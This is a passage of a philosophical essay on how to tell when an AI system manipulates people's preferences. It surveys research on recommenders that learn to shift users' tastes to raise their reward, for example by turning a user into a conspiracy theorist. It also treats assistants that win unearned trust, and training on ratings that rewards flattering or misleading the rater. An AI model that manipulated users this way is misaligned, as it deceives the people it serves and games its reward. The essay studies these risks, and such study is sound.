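Some philosophers doubt that the critic can leave morality out. Sleat (2025), in *Against realist ideology critique*, argues that the attempt is misguided, and *Ideology and Suffering* argues that theorists of this kind struggle to explain the interests that lead them to criticise self-justifying power at all. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, finds a related tension in Williams, who wanted to draw political norms from politics itself. The objection seems stronger against a charge of manipulation, which also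 needs a moral premise, than against the claim that a belief rests on bad evidence, which one can establish without any view about justice. Aytac and Rossi do not claim to supply a moral premise. Their test removes a particular justification for a power and leaves open whether the power is legitimate.

### Loyal citizens and trusting users

Schools in democracies are a hard case for this test. The state makes children attend, officials approve the curriculum, and the curriculum presents democracy as the best form of government. Suppose this schooling is the main reason nine in ten citizens believe it. Their belief also helps keep the system going, so both conditions appear to hold. Aytac and Rossi point out that a mathematics teacher's authority over her pupils has little to do with whether Pythagoras was right. That reply doesn't help here, because the lesson about democracy justifies the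 power of the state that requires it.

They also accept that every society needs some hierarchy to pass on its norms, and they worry only about hierarchy beyond that minimum, but they do not claim to know where the minimum lies. It may help more to look at what officials gain from the lesson. Officials have an obvious interest in teaching that the present government rules well, but much less in teaching that voters may throw them out, so self-serving bias is a poorer explanation of the second lesson. A school also does better if its pupils read serious critics of democracy, because their belief in it then has to survive a challenge.

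If a democratic school failed the test anyway, the state could not cite the nine in ten as proof that democracy is legitimate, just as China's government could not cite the students its new textbooks had won over. But the state could still argue that elections let people remove bad rulers without a war. Aytac and Rossi allow for such independent reasons, though they admit that their test might discredit the beliefs that support many states, companies and families.

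An AI assistant that makes its users trust AI assistants may pass or fail, depending on how it does so. Aytac and Rossi note that patients who know no medicine can still have good grounds for trusting doctors, because they can compare doctors' results with those of faith healers. Users can trust an assistant on similar grounds if the code it writes runs and the trains it recommends arrive. But if they check its medical advice by asking it whether the advice was sound, and trust it because the answer is reassuring, they have no independent evidence that the advice is good.

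No one at the company has to intend this. Aytac and Rossi trace the bias to people's loyalty to their own group, a loyalty that a chatbot may not have. But a company that kept whichever version users rated most trustworthy might get much the same result, because it would be selecting for reassurance, deserved or not. If users can easily switch to a competitor, it is less clear that the company stands over them in a hierarchy. But switching would not help much if every competitor's assistant encouraged the same trust.

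The test applies only to beliefs and attitudes that support someone's power, so whether it applies to the invented case depends on the policy. Suppose the policy frees AI companies from liability for their products' mistakes. To the extent that the assistant produced the converts' contentment, the 85% figure is not evidence that the companies deserve the exemption. If the policy is instead a new bus lane, the company probably has no stake in it, and the test gives no reason to discount the figure.

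## Can the baseline be what people would have wanted without the AI system?

An influence may have caused people to approve of it, so a critic might prefer a baseline that does not depend on their approval. One candidate is what people would have wanted if the AI system had never acted on them. In the invented case of the assistant and the policy, the assistant accounts for 6 points of support under this baseline, whether or not people approve of the change.

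This *no-AI baseline* improves on a comparison with what people wanted earlier, because people's tastes change even without AI. A boy who loves dinosaur videos at twelve will probably want something else at sixteen. If a recommender system keeps him on dinosaurs, his tastes at sixteen match his tastes at twelve, and a before-and-after comparison shows no influence. The no-AI baseline shows the system's influence, because he would have moved on without it.

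### A random feed as the natural path

The formal version of this baseline comes largely from two papers led by the computer scientist Micah Carroll. The first, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), studies systems that learn by trial and error to keep people engaged over a long period. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so such a system can increase engagement by changing what its users like. The researchers wanted designers to predict these changes before releasing a system, and to penalise it for moving users' tastes away from what they would "naturally" have become.

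Ideally, the natural path would be that of someone who could take in all the available content and fully control how her tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues used someone with a random feed instead. A random feed is at least not chosen for its effect on the person who sees it.

Their measure scores the items a user picks from the recommender's feed twice, first by her tastes when she picks them and then by her "natural" tastes, meaning those she would have had after the same time on a random feed. If the second total is much lower, she is enjoying things that she would not otherwise have cared for. The penalised system had to do well by her current, original and natural tastes at once.

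| Tastes used for scoring | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty lowered the score based on users' current tastes by about 30%, but it gave users a feed that they would also have liked if the recommender had left their tastes alone. However, these users were simulated, and the researchers had designed the simulation to reward changing their tastes.

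A real company would also have to estimate the natural path. When the researchers did this with a model trained on past choices, they estimated the unpenalised system's score by natural tastes at 2.05, when the true score was −1.09. The model still ranked the two systems correctly, but a company that looked only at the unpenalised system would have concluded that it served its users' natural tastes fairly well.

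A random feed also differs from life without a recommender, because it draws on what people have uploaded, and they upload what the existing recommender rewards. If creators have learned that angry videos spread, a random selection will include many angry videos.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The second paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), sets out a more general model without the random feed. An AI system acts in a series of steps, and a person scores each action. The rule that turns actions into scores is the person's *reward function*. Most AI research treats this function as fixed, but here it depends on the person's state of mind at each step, written $\theta_t$, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The system's actions can change that state.

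Carroll and colleagues write that anyone who says a system influenced a person must answer the question "relative to what?" Their answer is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that always does nothing, written $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. The *natural reward evolution* is the set of paths that the person's state of mind might take under this policy, with the probability of each. Another policy $\pi$ influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

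$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps. Any difference counts as influence, whether or not anyone intended or welcomes it. A language teacher who gives her pupils a love of Italian films has influenced them by this definition.

The paper's main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. If the system does nothing, he keeps his original outlook or goes back to it.

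| | System shows a conspiracy theory | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −100 | +10 |
| Bob's preferences once he has changed | +100 | −100 |

The scores for doing nothing come from another story in the paper's appendix, which has the same mathematics.

Now suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives each item when he sees it, much as a recommender adds up clicks. He hates the first conspiracy theory he sees, but it changes him, so he likes the second.

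| Steps | Always show | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

From the third step on, influencing Bob has a higher total score than doing nothing. Over $H$ steps, influence scores $100(H-2)$ and doing nothing scores $10H$, so the totals after ten steps are 800 and 100. Some of the appendix's tables put Bob's threshold earlier, which does not fit these scores, though they give the third step for the other story with the same mathematics. The system ends up converting Bob, although no designer told it to and he would have been appalled by the idea.

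Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person's change is permanent. If the system can earn a higher average score after the change than before it, influencing the person is always the best policy over a long enough horizon.

No choice of planning horizon rules out every kind of influence. A system that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but it would favor clickbait, which brings an immediate reward and loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon gives a system time to find slower kinds of influence, such as building up a habit.

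Giving the first video a more negative score would not justify adding up Bob's scores. If he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should score it at −1,000 instead of −100. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and there is no neutral scale for settling their dispute.

Adding up scores can even favour influencing a person who never prefers to be influenced. In another of the paper's examples, a man's original preferences give 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, he gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Both sets of preferences favour leaving him alone. Yet over three steps the system scores highest by influencing him twice and then stopping, for a total of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 points, compared with 15 for never influencing him.

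### Eight objectives

A designer can avoid some of these results by using other preferences for the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The third column below assumes that Bob starts with his original preferences and that the system has at least three steps.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
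| Real-time reward | Those he has at the time | Converts him | Pays the system to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Converts him | Any change passes if he is content at the end |
| Initial reward | Those he started with | Nothing | Can lock people into their old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had by then without the system | Nothing | Cannot improve on the natural path, and may still push people off it |
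| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at the time, as long as they follow the natural path | Nothing | Often leaves nothing else for the system to do |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Nothing | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the set | Somebody has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Nothing | Often permits only inaction |

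Final reward is the most permissive. Under it, the system would convert Bob even if it had only one step, because by the end of that step he would score the video at +100, whereas if left alone he would score his peace at +10. Carroll and colleagues think final reward resembles the common way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished answers. An answer that flatters or misleads the rater may have won her over by the time she rates it.

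Initial reward protects Bob only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believed them when the system first learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him, and if he later stopped believing them, it would try to convert him back.

The natural shifts objective is the most relevant here, since it evaluates outcomes by the preferences a person would have had without the AI system. It goes wrong in the case of Derek, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never gets round to it. Without an AI assistant, he would keep the ambition and still not write. The objective therefore implies that the best thing an assistant can do is push him into poetry. It does so, and he finds that he hates being a poet. The assistant has satisfied the preferences he would have had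 without it, but in doing so has changed the preferences he actually has.

The constrained objective prevents this by ruling out any departure from the natural path. That would also stop a therapy chatbot from helping people change, which is why they use one.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, is meant to allow good influence without requiring a definition of it. A policy passes only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. The system then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy beats. Taylor, for instance, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would think staying stuck is worst, as Taylor does now. So an assistant may encourage either career. Such agreement is rare, though.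 Bob's original preferences rule out every conspiracy theory, which leaves only inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, the designer should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

ParetoUD is a cautious criterion, but it favours whatever would have happened anyway. It rejects any alternative that is worse by even one set of preferences a person could reach, including those the man had when he despised the people across the river, before he took a job alongside them.

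### The same numbers in a different story

The most important finding for a critic of manipulation comes from the appendix's other story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or leave her tired. A nudge scores −100 under her tired preferences, and being left alone scores +10. Once she has energy, a nudge scores +100 and being left alone scores −100.

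The models of Bob and Diana are mathematically identical, so any objective that uses only the numbers must treat them alike. A system following such an objective will either leave both alone, which keeps Diana on the couch, or influence both, which turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues do not insist on this, since nudging someone who wants peace may be paternalistic. They argue that if the right answers for Bob and Diana do differ, the mathematics alone cannot determine them.

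An obvious reply is that the model leaves out something important that a better model would include. For example, conspiracy theories are usually false, whereas exercise is good for most people. Diana presumably also chose to install a personal trainer, while Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that a model could in principle include everything that matters, but doubt that designers could collect all of that information in practice.

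Even if they could, anyone who gives this reply concedes the point about the baseline. The system moves Bob and Diana equally far from their natural paths, so the distance cannot be what makes one case worse. The no-AI baseline can show that a system influenced someone, and perhaps by how much. To call that influence manipulation, a critic needs a further reason, such as one about truth, consent or the person's good.

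### Limits on departure

A regulator might still use the baseline as a precaution. Large departures from the natural path could trigger an investigation without anyone assuming that they are wrong, which is roughly how Carroll and colleagues used their measure in 2022. Kanwal and Tran, whose theory of layered preferences came up earlier, turn the idea into a limit. They compare a system's policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_0$ and measure the gap between the average preferences that the two would produce at each step:

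$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance. A system passes if the gaps add up to no more than a budget $B$ and no single gap exceeds a cap $\delta_{\max}$. This is one of five constraints in their proposal. Another forbids a system to make people's factual beliefs less accurate, which would help with Bob.

Kanwal and Tran suggest that the reference policy in education might be a human tutor rather than inaction. That seems sensible, because nobody wants a tutoring system to leave its pupils as they would have been with no teaching. But it gives whoever picks the tutor a good deal of power. A company could choose an unusually persuasive tutor and report that its product departs very little from the baseline.

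As it stands, the formula counts a lasting change again at every step. Suppose a tutoring system gives a child a lasting love of reading on the first day, which puts her 2 units from the baseline. The total reaches 20 after ten steps and 200 after a hundred, so any fixed budget eventually runs out, even though nothing has changed since the first day. The cap is supposed to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, so a system could move someone all the way to the cap in a single step.

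The formula also compares averages, so if a company applied it to all its users together, an assistant that moved half of them 10 points to the left and half 10 points to the right would show no influence. The 2024 definition would detect this because it compares the probabilities of whole paths. These faults look fixable, and Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch.

Deciding when the comparison should begin is harder. In the experiment on X, switching off the algorithmic feed did not undo its effects. If a company compares each new version of its assistant with what users would want if the assistant were switched off that year, it counts the lasting effects of earlier versions as part of the baseline. An assistant that permanently shifted its users' preferences by one point a year could pass ten annual tests with a limit of two points, even though those preferences would end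 up ten points from where they would have been without the assistant.

Any such limit requires a comparison group, because users' opinions of a system may not reveal its influence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system that adapted its advice to people's context changed their decisions, but not how they rated it. The company might have taken lower ratings as a warning. These users did report feeling more influenced than people whose AI lacked this feature, so asking directly was of some use. Because the comparison group also had an AI system, the experiment shows what one kind of personalisation added, but does not show what people would have decided without any AI.

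### What would replace it

For a whole population, "without the AI system" is ambiguous, because something always takes the system's place. Even in their small clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to decide what "doing nothing" means for a recommender that must show people something. They chose the news that a site ranking posts by users' votes would probably show, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. They still think the concept is useful for theory, and that designers should be especially cautious about influence where the concept is hard to define.

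"Without the AI system" could mean without one company's assistant or without any such assistant, and this ambiguity can hide a great deal of influence. Imagine five companies whose assistants all lean the same way on taxation. If one company withdrew its assistant, its users would switch to the other four and end up with much the same opinions. Each company could therefore show that people would want the same things without its product, even if the five together had substantially changed public opinion.

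A critic could answer by removing all five at once, but a country without any AI assistants would differ in other ways. Some people who lost their jobs to AI would still have them, and might care less about unemployment benefit. Their support for it would not exist without AI, but it came from being unemployed, and nobody manipulated them into it. To separate the assistants' persuasion from AI's other effects, the critic would need to imagine a world that has AI's economic effects but not its conversations.

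The baseline can also miss wrongdoing when the alternative would have been just as bad. Suppose an assistant tells its users a lie about a candidate that they would otherwise have heard on the radio that evening. The assistant has wronged them by lying, even though by the end of the evening they believe what they would have believed without it.

### When the natural path is unjust

Calling the baseline "natural" makes it sound better than it may be. Without the government's programme, the women in Andhra Pradesh would have gone on accepting dirty water. The programme was a serious intervention if we measure influence by departure from the natural path, and a strict limit on influence might have prevented it.

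An AI system could be in a similar position. In a country where the government controls every television channel, an assistant that answers questions about the government accurately may greatly change what people want. If a regulator capped how far the assistant could move people from what they would have wanted under state television alone, the cap would protect the government's influence. The more thoroughly the government had shaped opinion, the further accurate answers would be likely to move people, and the sooner the assistant would reach the cap.

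Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when people's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction, and that protecting their agency may then require intervention. This is surely right, but somebody then has to decide which natural paths are harmful, and Rosa and Martin, who disagreed about newspaper owners, would disagree about this too.

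### People who never use it

Even if everybody agreed on what life without the system means and that the natural path was perfectly just, a researcher would still have to find out what people would have wanted on that path. The obvious method is to withhold the system from some people at random and compare them with the rest. Kanwal and Tran cite such an experiment from before the 2018 US elections, in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. But these people still lived in a country where many others used Facebook.

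In a hypothetical country, everyone uses an AI assistant. Average support for a policy is 56 on a scale from 0 to 100, and it would have been 50 if the assistant had never existed. Researchers take the assistant away from one woman until its direct effect on her disappears. Her support falls only from 56 to 54, because the assistant still influences her through friends, journalists and parties. If the researchers repeated this with a thousand people scattered around the country, they would report that the assistant moves opinion by 2 points, when it has moved average support by 6.

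The arithmetic is simple. Let $d$ be the assistant's direct effect on a user, $s$ the number of points she moves for each point that the people around her move, and $m$ the total movement of the society. Then

$$m = d + sm, \quad \text{so} \quad m = \frac{d}{1-s}$$

With $d = 2$ and $s = \tfrac{2}{3}$, the society moves 6 points. The experiment measures only $d$, so it would give the same result in all of these societies:

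| Effect of other people ($s$) | What the experiment finds | How far the society moved |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 6 |
| 9/10 | 2 | 20 |

In the first row, people react against what they hear from others, so the experiment overstates the assistant's effect. The true effect is not always larger than the measured one, though imitation is common enough that it is more natural to worry that the experiment understates the effect.

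It is unclear which row is closest to real life. Kanwal and Tran say that people's preferences develop together through shared surroundings and social feedback, and that the indirect effects cannot be reduced to effects on individuals. They also cite evidence that access to generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work as a whole less diverse. This finding concerns creative work rather than political preferences, but it illustrates how a comparison between individuals can look reassuring while the group changes in a way nobody chose.

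Researchers could find more of the effect by withholding the assistant from whole towns. Suppose that in the invented country, half of other people's effect on the woman comes from within her town and half from national newspapers and parties. If her whole town gave up the assistant, its support would fall to 53, and the researchers would find 3 of the 6 points. To find all 6, they would need an otherwise identical country without the assistant.

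A company could make such comparisons easier by releasing its assistant in different regions at different times, as China's provinces introduced their new textbooks in different years. This works only while some regions are still waiting, and it misses any effects that reach those regions through national politics. A computer model cannot easily fill the gap afterwards. The model in the 2022 simulations could predict the natural path because it was trained on data from users of several recommenders. If everyone in a country has used the same few assistants for twenty years, the data has no such variety, so a model's predictions of what people would have wanted without the assistants would be guesses.

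## Can the baseline be what people would want if they were well informed?

In a country with state television, limiting how far an assistant may shift people's preferences would protect the government's influence. A critic can avoid this problem by comparing people's preferences with what they would want if they knew more. Accurate answers about the government would then bring people closer to the baseline, however much those answers changed their minds. The programme in Andhra Pradesh would also count as bringing people closer to it, since the women demanded clean water once they understood what they lacked.

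In the invented case, this *informed baseline* is the 52% support the policy would have if people had full information and time to think, though hardly anyone will ever have both.

### Semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney (2024) uses this baseline to define manipulation in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the addressee's behaviour in that choice "further away from the behavior that she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions". Conditions are semi-ideal if she has been shown all the available relevant information and has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the choice is. Information is available if humanity in general has access to it, for instance on the public internet.

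A person in these conditions may still misread the evidence or reason badly, and she has no secret information. Tarsney chose modest conditions so that researchers could put real people in them, at least roughly, and see what they choose, which is impossible with the perfectly rational adviser philosophers sometimes imagine.

The word "endorse" matters because the informed woman is judging what is appropriate for her actual, less informed self. Someone who has read everything about a tax doesn't need to read more before voting, but she might well advise her uninformed self to read more.

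For beliefs, "further away" can be a numerical distance. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that a tax will raise her bills, and would put it at 60% if informed. A message moves her further from 60% if it lowers her estimate to 30% or raises it to 90%. Tarsney calls such messages deceptive. For choices, he compares the option she would have picked without the message to the one she picks after it. The message is manipulative if, once informed, she would think the second option worse. So the definition still depends on what would have happened without the message, but only to establish which way she moved.

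The definition does not mention intentions. People disagree about whether AI systems have any, and sometimes no human has the relevant intention. If a campaign uses a chatbot to write thousands of personal text messages, some may mislead voters without anyone on the staff knowing.

Tarsney also avoids an objective standard of the good, under which a statement would be manipulative if it led people to do something harmful. Such a standard would permit an AI system to exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise so that people get fit. It would also require somebody, in practice the developer or a regulator, to decide what is good for people. Under Tarsney's standard, the person being addressed decides this herself once she has the information.

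Because this definition ignores intentions, honest mistakes can count as manipulation. Thormann objects in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that behavioural definitions like this one do not consistently separate deception from error. This may not matter to a regulator who only wants to reduce harm. It matters more to a critic who accuses a company of wrongdoing, because an assistant that quotes last year's tax threshold has not obviously wronged anyone.

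Much of ordinary politics would fail the test as well. Suppose a candidate gives a truthful but one-sided speech and wins over a voter who would have rejected her after hearing everything. The speech fails the test because it changed the voter's informed choice, yet few people would call it manipulation, partly because the other candidate speaks next. Tarsney can accept this result, since he wants a stricter standard for AI than for people. But a critic who adopts his definition can't assume that whatever fails the test is manipulation in the ordinary sense, which implies wrongdoing.

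To measure how misleading a system is, Tarsney would compare people's initial choices, their choices after exposure to its output, and the choices they endorse under conditions as close to semi-ideal as can be achieved. He thinks this is far too expensive to do at scale. Testing one model properly would take thousands of hours of human work, and a campaign might use its own modified version, which would need separate testing. He suggests collecting careful human judgements once for each generation of AI and using them to train other systems to spot misleading statements.

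### Real interests and elite domination

Political theorists used similar baselines long before chatbots. In *Power* (1974), Lukes argued that powerful people sometimes avoid conflict by shaping what others want, so that the others accept their place and have no grievances. If we assume that people without grievances genuinely agree with the arrangement, we rule out manipulated agreement by definition.

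Lukes needed an account of people's *real interests* to say that such power harms those who do not feel harmed. He identified these interests with what people would choose under "relative autonomy", and in particular independently of that power. He gave democratic participation as an example of how they might choose this way. Tarsney's conditions require information and time, but not independence from the suspected influence.

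Critics called this condescending, since it seems to let an academic tell the masses what they really want. In a later edition, Lukes replied that censorship and disinformation plainly mislead people, though never completely, and that one can recognise this without claiming privileged access to the truth. His account also leaves people to identify their own interests, but they have to do so under conditions that may not exist yet. Until those conditions exist, others can only guess what those interests are.

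The political scientist John Zaller defined *elite domination* in 1992 as a situation in which elites lead people to hold views they would not hold "if aware of the best available information and analysis". Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) points out in *The Case for Modelled Democracy* that Zaller did not think American public opinion fitted this description. He thought citizens mostly chose among the views on offer by following politicians and experts who shared their values.

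On this definition, adopting someone else's opinions is not in itself domination. A busy nurse who votes as her union recommends may be using a sensible shortcut, provided she would vote the same way after studying the evidence. The same applies if she follows an assistant's recommendation.

### Estimating informed opinion

Applying these definitions requires knowing opinions that most people never form. The political scientist James Fishkin runs what he calls deliberative polls, which give a representative sample of the public a couple of days of high-quality information and track how their views change. *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus 1998) instead estimates informed opinion statistically, using American election surveys from 1988 and 1992.

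Ahlstrom-Vij explains the method. Researchers ask people what policies they favour, record characteristics such as age, income, religion and party, and set a short quiz on political facts, such as which party controls Congress. They then fit a model $f(k, x)$, which gives the probability that a person with quiz score $k$ and characteristics $x$ supports a policy. Finally, they raise everyone's score to the maximum, leave everything else alone, and take the average:

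$$\text{informed support} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(k_{\max}, x_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of people in the survey. Keeping each person's characteristics fixed matters because well-informed people tend to be richer and better educated than the public as a whole. Simply polling them would give their interests too much weight.

In a later book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, Althaus (2003) found that actual and simulated public support differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. The simulated public was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on the proper limits of government. The difference was fairly often big enough to change which side seemed to have the majority.

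Ahlstrom-Vij applied the method to Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using a survey from the following year. In the sample, 49.4% had voted to remain. The estimate for a fully informed electorate was 54.5%, but it depended on which characteristics the model held fixed.

| Characteristics held fixed | Estimated informed vote to remain |
|---|---|
| Demographics, party and union membership | 54.5% |
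| Demographics only | 55.7% |
| Demographics, party, union membership and authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% |

All three estimates are above the actual figure, so the effect of information looks fairly robust in direction but not in size, which ranges from 2.5 to 6.3 points. The assistant in the invented case moved support by 6 points, so that much uncertainty could change the verdict.

Statistics alone cannot determine what the model should hold fixed. A model that held nothing fixed would describe an average informed person rather than anyone in particular. If it held all of a person's attitudes fixed, information could not change her opinion. Ahlstrom-Vij would hold fixed the traits that define a person politically, such as her party, and let her other attitudes vary.

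A more serious weakness is that these studies compare people who already know different amounts. Those who follow politics closely may differ from their neighbours in ways that no survey records. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that researchers can control for any specific factor a critic names, and that no electoral system would be legitimate if the possibility of an unknown factor were disqualifying. This is a fair defence of the method in general, but a particular estimate could still be inaccurate.

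Well-informed people's opinions may also be products of influence. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, found that partisan divisions in 2008 were strongest among voters who knew the most about politics, on issues as unrelated as Iraq and handguns. He suspects that many of these voters took their positions from party leaders. If so, a simulation that raises everyone's political knowledge score partly simulates a public that has heard more from its parties.

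AI could make this worse. If the people who talk to assistants most also learn the most political facts from them, the assistants' influence would appear in the model as an effect of knowledge. The estimate of informed opinion would then move in whatever direction the assistants lean.

### A better total with more people misled

Althaus estimated that an individual's probability of supporting a policy changed by 12.8 percentage points on average, about twice the change in total support. Some people moved toward support and others away from it, so the changes partly cancelled out.

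The same thing can happen when an influence brings a population closer to its informed opinion. Informed support is 52%, and the invented assistant raises actual support from 44% to 50%, so the gap falls from 8 points to 2. Here is one way 100 people could produce those figures.

| People | Without the assistant | With the assistant | If informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Support | Support | Support |
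| 42 | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |
| 4 | Oppose | Oppose | Support |
| 4 | Oppose | Support | Support |
| 6 | Oppose | Support | Oppose |
| 4 | Support | Oppose | Support |

Fourteen people changed their minds, and ten of them moved away from the opinion they would hold if informed. Perhaps the assistant told ten opponents that the policy would lower their bills, which was true for four of them and false for the other six. It might also have told four supporters, wrongly, that the policy would close their bus route. With the assistant, 14 people in 100 hold an opinion that they would reject if informed, compared with 8 without it.

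Tarsney's definition concerns the effect on an addressee, so a critic could say that the assistant's statements manipulated those ten people. A defender who quoted only the totals could say that the assistant had improved public opinion. The total decides the result of a referendum, but six people's bills still go up.

An experiment might not reveal the difference. If researchers randomly assigned people to no assistant, the assistant or a full briefing, they would find support of 44%, 50% and 52%, but they would find the same if only six people had changed their minds and all six had moved towards their informed opinion. Asking the same people before the conversation, after it and after a briefing would help. But people may stick to what they have just said, as the seriously ill patients did when they learned about the pre-ticked boxes, so the conversation might still influence their final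 answers.

### Who chooses the information?

Nobody can read everything about a tax, so someone has to decide what goes into the briefing. A poor selection of facts can mislead even if every fact is true. Tarsney gives the example of a news channel that constantly reports crimes by members of one group, which suggests that the group commits unusually many crimes, although no presenter says so.

Leaving the selection to experts may not be safe. *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?* (Hochschild, 2012) describes cases in which American leaders largely agreed and were badly wrong. In the early twentieth century, political and social leaders developed racial science and eugenics. Around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, between two thirds and nine tenths of Americans accepted the government's claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

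The informed baseline does better in the second case, because a fair briefing would have included a United Nations inspector's public conclusion that Iraq most likely had no such weapons. But people who are well informed by the standards of their time can still share its errors. A briefing on race in 1910 would probably have contained a good deal of racial science, because respected people were producing it.

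Zaller once described an idealised country, Purple Land, in which science-minded experts develop the policies that the public then hears about. He now thinks interest groups and political intellectuals play a larger part in starting new partisan policies. So people with a stake in the answer may supply much of the "best available" analysis.

AI systems may also supply much of the information that would make people well informed. Suppose five companies' assistants lean the same way on taxation, and websites use them to write most new articles on the subject. A voter who read everything available would absorb the same slant. The support a tax would have if voters were well informed might then rise along with its actual support, and the companies could say that they had merely brought the public closer to informed opinion.

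The best reply is Lukes's condition of independence, which requires only that the briefing be free of the suspected influence. Neither a company accused of manipulation nor its assistant should write the briefing. Supporters and opponents of the tax could each write half and check the other side's half for omissions. They could also rely on sources that do not depend on the assistants, such as the tax authority's accounts, even if an assistant has since summarised them.

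The critic can then use several briefings to test whether the selection matters. If three briefings produced informed support of 51%, 52% and 53%, it would hardly matter which was best. If they produced 43%, 52% and 61%, nobody could tell whether the assistant's 6 points had brought the public closer to informed opinion. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging the results of several reasonable statistical models for a similar reason, though averaging does not remove a mistake that all the models share.

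### Reaching the informed choice by bad means

An assistant might invent a statistic about school meals to win over a woman who would have supported the tax anyway if she had read the real figures. She now makes the choice she would endorse if informed, so by Tarsney's definition the statement was not manipulative with respect to that choice. Many people would still say the assistant manipulated her.

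Tarsney can answer that the statement was deceptive, because it moved her beliefs about school meals away from the ones she would hold if informed. Tarsney can also point out that the definition concerns what a statement "tends" to do. A false statistic may lead one woman to her informed choice by luck, but invented statistics will not reliably do so.

The informed baseline is less helpful when nobody acquires a false belief. Suppose an assistant nags a man every evening until he agrees to vote for a tax he would have supported after reading about it. Tarsney deliberately judges outcomes rather than processes, because a trustworthy adviser may lead people to wise choices without their deliberating. A defender could consistently say that the nagging was wrong without being misleading, but then the informed baseline covers only part of what people object to when they complain of manipulation.

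### When the influence changes values

Ahlstrom-Vij argues that a person's real preferences are the ones she would have if informed. He imagines someone who votes for a cut in immigration because she thinks it will help the economy, and then learns that it will hurt it. She regrets her own vote more than a stranger's identical vote. Ahlstrom-Vij explains this by saying that she acted against what she had wanted all along.

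This is convincing because she wanted a stronger economy throughout. Someone who wanted less immigration for its own sake could learn the same fact and have no regrets. Information corrects people's mistakes about how to get what they want, but it may not reverse an influence's effect on their values.

Suppose an assistant gradually makes a woman care less about child poverty and more about national prestige. At the start, she would have supported a tax to fund school meals if she had been well informed. Ten years later, she would oppose it even after reading every relevant fact, and she would endorse her opposition. If a critic uses her informed opinion at that point as the baseline, the assistant's latest message against the tax looks like an improvement.

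The best reply is again to require a baseline independent of the assistant's influence. The critic should ask what she would have wanted, if well informed, before the assistant changed her values, or study similar people whom it has not reached. Applying the test to every message is not enough, because each message could change the values by which she judges the next. This may not be a serious problem in the short term, since the experiments on chatbots and feeds found that deep attitudes changed less than opinions on particular policies and events, and information can often correct those opinions.

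But relying on someone's earlier values can also protect the wrong ones. If the man who despised the people across the river held false beliefs about them, information would correct those. If his contempt did not depend on any belief, though, his earlier self could read everything about them and still object to losing it. Upbringing is a harder case, because parents start shaping a child's values before she has settled ones for the critic to go back to.

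## Can manipulation be identified by its means alone?

A four-year-old has no settled values that could serve as a baseline, yet people can usually tell whether her parents are explaining things to her or frightening her. A critic of manipulation could judge influence on adults in the same way, by asking only how someone produced their preferences, without comparing those preferences with others. Tarsney's definition instead classifies a message by where it leads people.

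Identifying manipulation by its means alone would save a great deal of work. To show that an assistant lied to a million people, a critic needs its conversation logs and some reliable facts. She does not need to know what the country would have wanted if the assistant had never existed, or what everyone would think after a week of reading. But she still needs an account of which means are bad.

### Four accounts of bad means

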